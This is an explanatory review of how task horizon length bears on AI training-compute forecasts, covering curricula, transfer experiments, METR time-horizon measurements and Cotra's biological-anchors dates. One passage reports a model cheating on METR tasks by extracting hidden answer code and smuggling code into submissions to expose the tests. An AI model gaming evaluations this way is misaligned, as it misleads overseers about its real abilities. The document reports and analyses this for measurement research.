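In this model, a reward for each correct step would bring the same improvement as a curriculum. The curriculum makes an otherwise impossible task feasible, but with either method long tasks still take more compute than short ones. There are H stages, each with batches that grow in proportion to H and attempts up to H questions long. If every stage takes a similar number of updates, total compute grows with the cube of H, so doubling the length multiplies compute by eight. In Cotra's formula, doubling the horizon only doubles the compute.

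The proof also assumes that the model has a reasonable chance of succeeding at each new position when it gets there, and that it doesn't forget earlier ones. Chained questions suit these assumptions because every stage resembles the last, whereas the tenth month of a real project may require something the first nine didn't.

### What the h1 curriculum achieved

Motwani and colleagues tested the idea on a model with 3 billion parameters. Their curriculum ran from single questions to chains of five, with 200 training steps at each length. They compared this curriculum with other ways of using the same amount of compute.

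| Training | 1 question | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 35% | 20% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single questions only | 87% | 37% | 21% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 83% | 43% | 20% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Even mix of lengths | 83% | 13% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Curriculum | 86% | 59% | 36% | 19% | 9.8% |

Only the curriculum improved performance at every length. Each stage also prepared the model for the next. For example, training on chains of up to three questions raised its success on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, which gave the following stage more successes to learn from. The final model still failed nine out of ten chains of five easy questions.

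The even mix did surprisingly badly here. An even mix worked in the ScaleLogic experiments, but those continued until the model reached 90% accuracy, while these used a fixed amount of compute. With more compute, the even mix might have caught up.

The curriculum also improved results on tasks unlike the training questions. The model's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, and its score on a set of logic problems rose from 23% to 47%. Scores on some other tasks changed little, and the geometry score fell slightly.

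In a further experiment, the researchers kept the total number of training problems the same but included more short chains and fewer long ones. With a mild shift towards short chains, the model did as well as before but had to train on more tokens in total. A developer might accept that trade, because long examples are often scarce and expensive to collect. But it would raise a forecast of training compute, because training on more tokens takes more compute.

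### Evidence on transfer from short to long

A developer could skip training on long tasks if skills learned on short ones carried over fully. *R-HORIZON* (2025) tested this by giving a 7-billion-parameter model chains of eight mathematics problems. The model solved 94% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have completed about 59% of the chains, but it completed only 12%.

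| RL training data | Single problems | Chains of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 11.8% |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 8.4% |
| Chains of two | 95.4% | 21.4% |
| Chains of four | 94.6% | 50.6% |

Training on single problems made the model slightly better at them and slightly worse at chains of problems. Training on chains of four raised its accuracy on chains of eight most of the way to the level its accuracy on single problems would predict. The model seems to have learned something about handling several problems in a row that also helped on chains twice as long. Untrained models tended to use too much of their thinking on the early problems, and some stopped before the end. Training on chains of two improved how the model divided its thinking among the problems.

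With chains of two, the researchers also tried giving a reward only if both answers were right, instead of checking just the last one. This raised success on chains of eight from 21.4% to 26.8%.

Kim and colleagues' Sudoku agents could often solve longer puzzles than they had trained on. Together, these results suggest that training on moderately long tasks carries over to somewhat longer ones of the same kind. They give much less reason to expect that training on single steps will carry over to long tasks.

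*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (October 2026) found a sharper limit. After training on four-step tasks, the model succeeded on 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. The tasks involved processing tables, and the model chose between two possible actions at each step, so its 50% accuracy in the later stages of the 16-step tasks was no better than guessing.

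Part of the difficulty was that every step created another table, so by the later stages the model saw many more than it had in training. When the researchers showed it the contents of only the tables needed for the next action, the same model completed all 20 of the eight-step tasks and 18 of the 20 long ones, without further training. It had evidently learned the actions but couldn't find the relevant information among so many tables.

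That display also gave the model a hint, because the researchers used the correct answer to decide which tables to show. On the 16-step tasks, they tried to separate the effect of this hint from the effect of showing less. The model completed 7 of 20 tasks when they named the relevant tables but still showed all the contents, and 19 when they named the same tables and hid the other contents. When they showed only the two newest tables, which requires no knowledge of the answer, it still completed none. A developer can therefore help a model trained on short tasks complete longer ones by hiding irrelevant information, but in real work someone or something has to identify what is relevant.

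Training on full-length tasks worked well and didn't obviously take much more compute. A separate copy of the model was trained on 50 tasks of 16 steps each and then finished 17 of 20 new ones. Those 50 tasks contained 800 actions, the same number as the 200 four-step tasks used to train the other copy, which learned little about long tasks. The longer tasks had longer prompts, so they took more compute per action. This comparison is for imitation, in which the model is shown the right action at every step. Full-length training would compare much less favorably under RL with a single reward at the end.

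The same study trained a 27-billion-parameter model on simulated science experiments. After training only on tasks of up to 24 actions, the model completed 26 of 30 attempts at such tasks but only 5 of 30 at tasks of more than 40 actions. The long tasks were also of different kinds, so length wasn't the only obstacle. Training on a mixture of lengths instead raised the model's accuracy at predicting the correct next action from 70% to 82%, but reduced the number of tasks it completed from 46 of 90 to 27. Adding long examples therefore doesn't always help, at least when the model learns only from correct attempts and doesn't practice recovering from its own mistakes.

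### Whether horizon length can predict compute

These substitutes make Cotra's formula hard to use. In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a review for Epoch AI, Pablo Villalobos tentatively concluded that forecasters can't use horizon length in practice to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI. Anyone who puts the full length of a task into the formula will overestimate the compute, because developers can do most of the training on shorter tasks. How much compute this saves depends on the method, and nobody knows which methods developers will use.

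The horizon is also hard to measure. One approach is to train many models on the task and fit a scaling law, but this takes a great deal of careful work, and even leading laboratories have made mistakes in such experiments. The results also apply only to current training methods.

The other approach is to reason about how long the feedback loops are. Someone learning to run a company gets much of the useful feedback in far less than months or years, for example from a customer's reaction or a failed negotiation. But nobody knows how to divide the job into pieces with short feedback loops, or how much each piece matters. Villalobos recommended keeping a broad range of possible horizons, as Cotra did, and perhaps leaning towards the shorter ones, because researchers had often found ways to turn long problems into short ones.

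He still thought it likely that models would need some training at longer horizons. He suggested estimating the compute for each phase of training separately and adding the results. Pretraining would have a very short horizon, feedback on whole answers a longer one, and practice on complete projects the longest. He had not tested this method, and it requires knowing how many long trials the last phase needs.

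That phase may be unavoidable for work that leaves no record and offers no reliable check along the way. Pretraining and imitation need examples to copy, milestone rewards need someone who can recognise progress, and a curriculum needs shorter tasks that exercise the same skills. All of these may be missing when the task is to choose a research direction that will be fruitful in five years. A model might still do it well by applying what it learned elsewhere, as people sometimes do, but if it doesn't, the developer has to let it try and wait for the results.

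Compute would not rule this out if the model needed only a modest number of attempts. At 160 million tokens per subjective year, DeepSeek could run about 150,000 year-long attempts with the compute it used to pretrain V4-Pro, not counting the compute for attention. If a well-prepared model needs a few thousand attempts, Shah's argument holds even for tasks this long. If it needs 15 million, the last phase takes 100 times as much compute as pretraining. The tasks in the experiments with chained questions and table workflows are too short to show which number is closer to the truth.

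## How fast the tasks AI systems can complete are getting longer

METR measures how models trained at full scale perform on tasks that take people anywhere from seconds to more than a working day. The length of the tasks these models can complete has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. It is less clear why, and the possible explanations have very different implications for training compute.

### How METR measures a time horizon

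METR first measures how long people take to complete its tasks. In early 2026 it had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. About four people typically attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

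METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded. For those, it used an expert's figure instead. The people it times have never seen the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might be quicker.

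Next, the model makes six attempts at each task, within a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check for attempts that succeeded by cheating. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks per model.

METR then fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task and p is the model's chance of completing it, so p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. α and β are fitted to the model's results, with less weight on each task in a large family of similar ones. Since log₂ t rises by 1 whenever t doubles, every doubling of task length divides the odds by the same factor.

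At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log₂ t = α/β. At 80%, the odds are 4 and their logarithm is 1.39, so log₂ t = (α − 1.39)/β. The table shows the curve for an invented model with a two-hour time horizon and β = 0.69, which makes the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles.

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
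| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. For real models, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single faulty task could change the result.

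### The rate of growth

METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. In the March 2025 paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204, or about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision, enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and gave new estimates. The table shows doubling times in days, with confidence intervals where METR gives them. The last column converts the newer figures into growth per year.

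| Models released | Older tasks | Newer tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17 times |

The 196.5-day figure combines two sets of measurements, because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the newer tasks.

Part of the apparent speed-up comes from the change of tasks. The newer collection lowered the time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Even on the older tasks, horizons grew faster in recent years, but the confidence intervals for growth over the whole period and since 2023 overlap.

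On the newer tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had one of 5 hours 20 minutes. The time horizon doubled 6.5 times in 32 months, or about once every five months.

Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

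METR's newest update, published in November 2026, is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A news article about it, Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days). The article takes both figures from another outlet, The Information, so they are less reliable than those in METR's own tables.

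### The limits of the measurements

Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had then. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. If a model completes nearly all the long tasks, there are almost no failures to show the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends heavily on a few tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve.

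In June 2026, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how METR treated a few runs (METR, 2026). METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass.

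| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

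Smaller details of the analysis also affect the estimates. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which lowered its time horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for earlier ones.

The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allows for uncertainty in the human times, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is less sensitive because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every model's horizon by that factor, which leaves the doubling time unchanged.

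An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For instance, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more of METR's data.

The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans may not always add the same difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each task is for AI. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily with the logarithm of time elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

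Models crossed most of that flat stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of an hour in February 2025, so growth over those two years may exaggerate how much the models improved. The flat stretch doesn't explain the growth that followed. Horizons rose from 60 minutes to 320 over the next nine months, doubling about every 110 days, or every 130 days if the later correction lowered the last figure by the full 20%.

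### Growth in other kinds of work

METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several powers of ten. Even within software, the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. In the failed attempts METR read for the March 2025 paper, later models recovered from mistakes much better than GPT-4 did, but still struggled when feedback was unclear or they had to look for information.

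The recent acceleration may also cover fewer fields than the general trend. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on another measure, which tested models without outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison, too little to detect a small change.

Data from inside AI companies suggest much shorter horizons for everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures published by OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's trend. The extrapolation gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. OpenAI's central estimate for its own work is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9 minutes, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 and 177 times as long. Comparing the same models on both scales reduces the ratios to 33 and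 41. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts.

The extrapolated figures are task lengths converted from scores on an index of many benchmarks, not METR's own measurements. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If a fifth of a company's requests are impossible as written, a model can complete at most 80% of them, however short they are. Naam's figures are therefore weaker evidence for the exact size of the gap than for the claim that METR's clean, automatically scored tasks overstate the models' abilities.

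### Fewer mistakes per step

One explanation for the growth is that models have become more reliable at each step. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) says that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the individual steps. If every mistake is final, the chance of completing n steps at reliability p is pⁿ, as before. Setting this equal to one half gives the number of steps a model completes half the time:

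pⁿ = 0.5

n × ln p = ln 0.5

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When mistakes are rare, n is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the task length. Raising accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it multiplies the task length by ten. Time horizons could therefore double every seven months simply because error rates halve in the same period.

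This would count against premise 4, that models must learn the valuable abilities from long trials, because a developer can use short trials to improve a model's performance on a single step. The training compute needed for a longer horizon would then depend on how quickly errors fall as compute grows, and task length would have no separate effect. The amount could still be large. If halving the error rate took ten times as much compute, a tenfold longer horizon would take about 2,000 times as much.

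*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this kind of reliability separately from planning and knowledge. The researchers gave language models the plan and the facts they needed, so the models only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Larger models stayed correct for many more turns, even when smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single turn.

But reliability per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their context already contained their earlier ones. Making the model larger didn't fix this, but models that reasoned before answering were much less affected and could complete far longer tasks. The formula with a constant p therefore overestimates how much longer tasks can get when single-step reliability improves, at least for models that don't reason first.

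### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's results without dividing tasks into steps. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

T₅₀ is an AI agent's 50% time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

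The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate q, which is ln q / ln 0.5 times T₅₀. Using a doubling time of seven months, Ord calculated how long the horizon at each higher success rate would take to reach the current 50% horizon.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 1 year |
| 90% | 1/7 | 2 years |
| 99% | 1/70 | 4 years |
| 99.9% | 1/700 | 6 years |

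A model with a 50% horizon of a 40-hour week would have a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's results roughly as well as METR's own, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts 80% horizons about 3.1 times shorter than 50% horizons, while METR found them four to six times shorter, so real success rates fall more gradually with task length than it predicts. Success rates for people fall even more gradually. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and over 20% of the 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would mean about 6%.

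A gradual fall could mean that the chance of failure drops as a task proceeds, perhaps because agents or people correct earlier mistakes. Ord (2026) adopted this view and concluded that AI agents probably do not have a constant failure rate. Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve can't establish this, because it combines tasks of different difficulty.

For example, suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The average success rate takes 2.6 hours to fall to 50%, then another 7.4 hours to fall to 25%. The failure rate appears to drop, although it is constant within every task, because the remaining successes on longer tasks are mostly on the easy kind. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

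If the failure rate is constant, four attempts at a one-hour task carry as much total risk as one attempt at a four-hour task. The task length at which all four attempts succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the ordinary time horizon, the length at which a single attempt succeeds half the time. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found it shorter by a factor of only 2.33 to 2.39. In Zhao's model, which allows tasks to differ in difficulty, this implies that the failure rate rises by about half each time the agent's progress through a task doubles.

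That conclusion assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a separate one-hour task. Zhao tested this on artificial tasks in four experiments with two open reasoning models. In each experiment, asking for twice as many steps lowered the models' accuracy on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. METR's results could therefore mean that failures become more likely late in a task, or that long tasks are harder from the start.

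### Longer training attempts and larger token budgets

Another possible explanation for the faster growth since 2024 is that developers have deliberately trained models on longer tasks with RL. METR suggested this in its March 2025 paper, as quoted by the AI Futures Project. METR expected such training to keep growth above the 2019–2024 trend, but warned that the improvement might be a one-time gain from taking the easiest opportunities.

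Epoch AI's results fit this explanation, since programs can check answers in programming and mathematics, making both fields natural targets for RL. The timing supports it less clearly. ryan_greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, says there had been reasonable arguments that a large increase in RL might produce an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. Developers greatly increased RL, but time horizons grew without any very large jumps. The post estimates that they doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer term.

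If time horizons are growing mainly because models train on longer attempts, continued growth would need either rapidly increasing RL compute or fewer attempts, since a tenfold longer attempt takes at least ten times as much compute. Developers can increase RL compute quickly while it is a small part of their total training compute, but once it is a large part, it can't grow much faster than the total. Time horizons would then probably grow more slowly unless training methods improved.

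Some of the growth may also come from compute used in the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit on compute for each attempt changed both how capable agents appeared and how fast they seemed to be improving. A model that can make good use of ten million tokens gains more from a high limit than one that loses track of the task after a hundred thousand. The developer may have used training compute to produce that ability, but the ten million tokens take additional compute when the model runs.

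### General planning skills

The AI Futures Project proposes that long tasks depend on a limited set of general skills, such as memory, organisation, planning and learning how to learn, which people use to break a large project into a series of smaller ones. For example, Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook over twenty years in stages, first programming the site, then raising money, then hiring staff. In its view, he needed many ordinary skills and the ability to combine them, but no separate skill for twenty-year projects.

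On this view, going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks requires more new skills than going from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks, although both are increases of roughly 100,000 times. Each doubling of the time horizon should therefore be easier than the last, so the horizon should grow faster than exponentially.

Suppose a model starts with a one-hour horizon, the first doubling takes 200 days, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

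| Doublings | Time horizon | Days at a constant rate | Days if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 hours | 1,000 | 819 |
| 10 | About 6 working months | 2,000 | 1,303 |
| 20 | About 500 working years | 4,000 | 1,757 |

The first n doublings take 200 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 days, which never exceeds 2,000 days, so the time horizon would become infinite within five and a half years. An infinite horizon would only mean that the chance of success no longer fell below 50% as tasks got longer. This is arguably already true of competent programmers, even though METR's human testers, who tended to give up, had a one-hour horizon.

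If this is right, Cotra's formula overestimates the compute for very long tasks, because a model that had learned to manage a six-month project would need little further training to manage a six-year one. Learning to manage the six-month project could still take an enormous amount of compute. Cotra thought that learning to plan and to learn new skills might require trials lasting subjective months or years, so short trials may not teach the general skills.

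The growth figures don't yet show that this is happening. In its March 2025 paper, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Doubling times have since shortened, as the theory predicts, but a temporary boost from RL would also shorten them.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different patterns, apart from the speed of growth.

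| Explanation | Newer models' success curves | Where horizons grow fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer mistakes per step | Same shape, moved towards longer tasks | Wherever single steps improve |
| RL on longer tasks | Largest gains up to about the length of training attempts | Work that a program can check |
| General planning skills | Flatter, with length mattering less | Most kinds of work |

Task length doesn't yet seem to matter less for newer models. METR's original formula gives each model its own β, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian compared this with a version that gives all models the same β, and the simpler version predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. If newer models had acquired general planning skills, their success should have fallen less steeply with length, and a shared β should have predicted worse. However, the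 collection has so few long tasks that a recent change could easily go unnoticed.

Results from repeated attempts are evidence against the simplest version of the reliability explanation, in which models fail only through random slips. If that were correct, six independent attempts at a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing would all have the same result about 3% of the time. GPT-5 had the same result every time on about two thirds of the tasks near its time horizon. Zhao cites figures from Nguyen and Fithian showing that, across METR's data, every attempt had the same result in 83% of the sets of attempts at a task, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

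Much of a model's failure on long tasks therefore comes from steps in the particular task that it consistently can't do, and longer tasks may contain more of these steps. Time horizons would then grow as models gain the abilities they lack, which they would not get from general practice at being careful. Whether a model needs long trials to learn an ability depends on the ability. It could learn to use an unfamiliar programming tool from short exercises, but perhaps not to notice in the third week of a project that the original design was wrong.

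A developer could test the role of RL by giving several copies of one pretrained model the same amount of RL compute but different limits on the length of attempts. If the copy trained on one-hour tasks did as well on 20-hour tasks as the copy trained on 20-hour ones, long training attempts would be unnecessary at that length. If each copy's success rate dropped off on tasks just over its own limit, time horizons would depend on long training attempts. If all the copies above a certain limit did well on much longer tasks, that would be strong evidence of general planning skills. The final test would also have to allow every copy the same amount of compute, so that none did better merely by using more tokens.

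The test would also need many more long tasks with measured human times. Timing four people on each of 50 month-long tasks would take about 33,000 hours of skilled work, or nearly 17 working years.

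## What horizon length does to forecasts based on compute

A longer horizon makes the forecast date later by however long developers take to obtain the extra compute. Forecasters usually calculate this delay using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. A developer with three times as much compute and algorithms twice as efficient has six times as much effective compute.

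Suppose a developer can afford C FLOP today, and its effective compute grows g-fold every year. After t years it can afford C × gᵗ, so it reaches a requirement of R after:

t = log(R / C) / log g

If a longer horizon multiplies the requirement by M, the developer needs M × R instead. The extra wait is:

Delay = log M / log g

Neither R nor C appears in the second formula, so two forecasters can agree about the delay even if they disagree about how much compute short tasks require.

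In Cotra's formula, compute rises in proportion to the horizon, so M is the ratio of two horizons. Relative to a horizon of one subjective second, M is 1,000 for 17 minutes, 100,000 for 28 hours, and 10 million for about four months. The table gives the delay in years at three rates of growth.

| Growth in effective compute per year | M = 1,000 | M = 100,000 | M = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7-fold (measured) | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.8 |
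| 3.6-fold (Cotra's expectation) | 5.4 | 9.0 | 12.6 |
| 1.8-fold (Cotra's assumptions once spending reaches its cap) | 11.8 | 19.6 | 27.4 |

The first two rates come from a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which uses data from Epoch AI. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold, because compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3.0 times more efficient. (It is a coincidence that 3.6 appears twice.)

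The lowest rate follows from Cotra's assumptions about the more distant future. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, she assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025 to 2040, then grow more slowly until it reached 1% of GDP, after which it would grow with the economy at about 3% a year. Epoch AI reports that she also assumed the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. Once spending reaches its cap, these assumptions give growth of 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold a year.

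A ten-million-fold increase in required compute therefore delays the forecast by about seven years at the measured growth rate, and by much longer if growth slows. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year for three years after reaching the short-horizon requirement, then grew only 1.8-fold a year, the delay would be about 18 years.

### Cotra's weights and dates

Cotra spread her probability over six hypotheses about how much compute training a transformative model would have taken with the algorithms of 2020. Three use the short, medium and long horizons, and the others compare training with different biological processes.

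| Hypothesis | Median requirement | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain's computation from birth to age 32, with an allowance for less efficient training | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Long horizon, with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
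| More than any of these | Not estimated | 10% |

Epoch AI's summary swaps two of these figures, giving 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one. The table follows Cotra's own text.

Cotra called the long horizon a cautious "naive default" and thought there was an 80% chance that the compute estimated for it, or less, would be enough. She considered the medium horizon most likely because of possible shortcuts, such as human feedback and breaking tasks into steps. If learning a new skill naively required trials of several subjective months, she found it highly plausible that shortcuts would reduce this by a factor of 100 to 1,000, to hours or days. Reaching the short horizon would take a reduction by a factor of 100,000 to a million.

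Combining the compute requirements with her assumptions about growth gave a median date of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. According to Epoch AI, the calculation put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030 and 78% before 2100. The result depended heavily on the inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the median as 2090 with her conservative settings and 2040 with her aggressive ones.

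In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. Shorter horizons were one of the main reasons. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including the hardest science. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, since the resulting systems could help automate everything else. A model that writes code and runs many small experiments gets feedback quickly, and it might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does.

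She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that training would need about as much compute as scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain. That implies a horizon of about one subjective second, compared with a median of 32 in her original short-horizon range. Shortening the horizon 32-fold brings the forecast date forward by 2.7 years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year.

Cotra changed her view of whether the first transformative models would need to be able to learn to master complex new skills, not her view of how much compute long-horizon training takes. She wrote that she had seen little evidence that a model could learn to master such skills with much less compute than her report implied. Her revision therefore leaves the 10³⁸ FLOP estimate unchanged for any task that requires this ability.

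### Faster growth than the forecast assumed

Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error in Cotra's date to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times more efficient each year, but Epoch AI measured a factor of 3.0. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no model can yet do. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones such as image classification.

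Alexander also argues that the choice of horizon hardly matters. The most plausible case, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, is close to the average of all the others, so using it alone barely changes the forecast. He adds that the differences between horizons are small compared with the roughly twelve powers of ten that AI had to cross.

A rough calculation supports the first point better than the second. The table shows when effective compute would reach each of Cotra's median requirements if it grew at a constant rate from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in mid-2020.

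| Horizon | Median requirement | At 3.6-fold growth | At 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10³¹ FLOP | 2033 | 2027 |
| Medium | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long | 10³⁸ FLOP | 2046 | 2034 |

These dates differ from Cotra's own because her growth rate changes over time and her estimates are wide distributions, but they show how much each input matters. Correcting the growth rate moves the dates by 6 to 12 years, and going from a short horizon to a long one moves them by 7 to 13. Faster growth has made the horizon less important, but the difference between 2027 and 2034 still matters a great deal to anyone preparing for such systems.

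Alexander also says that METR's results rule out the horizon of seconds, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are not AGI. He confuses METR's time horizon with Cotra's short horizon, which describes only how soon a model gets feedback in training.

His argument against a horizon of years is stronger. Most projects take less than a year or divide into parts that do. He also asks whether the average employee of an AI company stays more than a year. If not, a series of people who each stay for less time can evidently do valuable work.

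### The largest training runs so far

Known training runs used far less compute than any of the three requirements. According to Epoch AI, Google's PaLM used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, about eight times as much as GPT-3. By the 6-FLOP rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining in 2026 took about 10²⁵ FLOP.

The largest runs in 2026 were probably much bigger than DeepSeek's. If the largest run has grown 3.6-fold a year, extrapolating from either GPT-3 or PaLM gives about 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026. This is a ten-thousandth of the short-horizon requirement, but Cotra's requirements assume the algorithms of 2020. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year since then, algorithms would be about 1,300 times more efficient, and the effective compute of the largest run would be a little over 10³⁰ FLOP.

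| Horizon | Requirement divided by estimated effective compute | Years remaining at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 7 | 0.8 |
| Medium | 21,000 | 4.2 |
| Long | 70 million | 7.6 |

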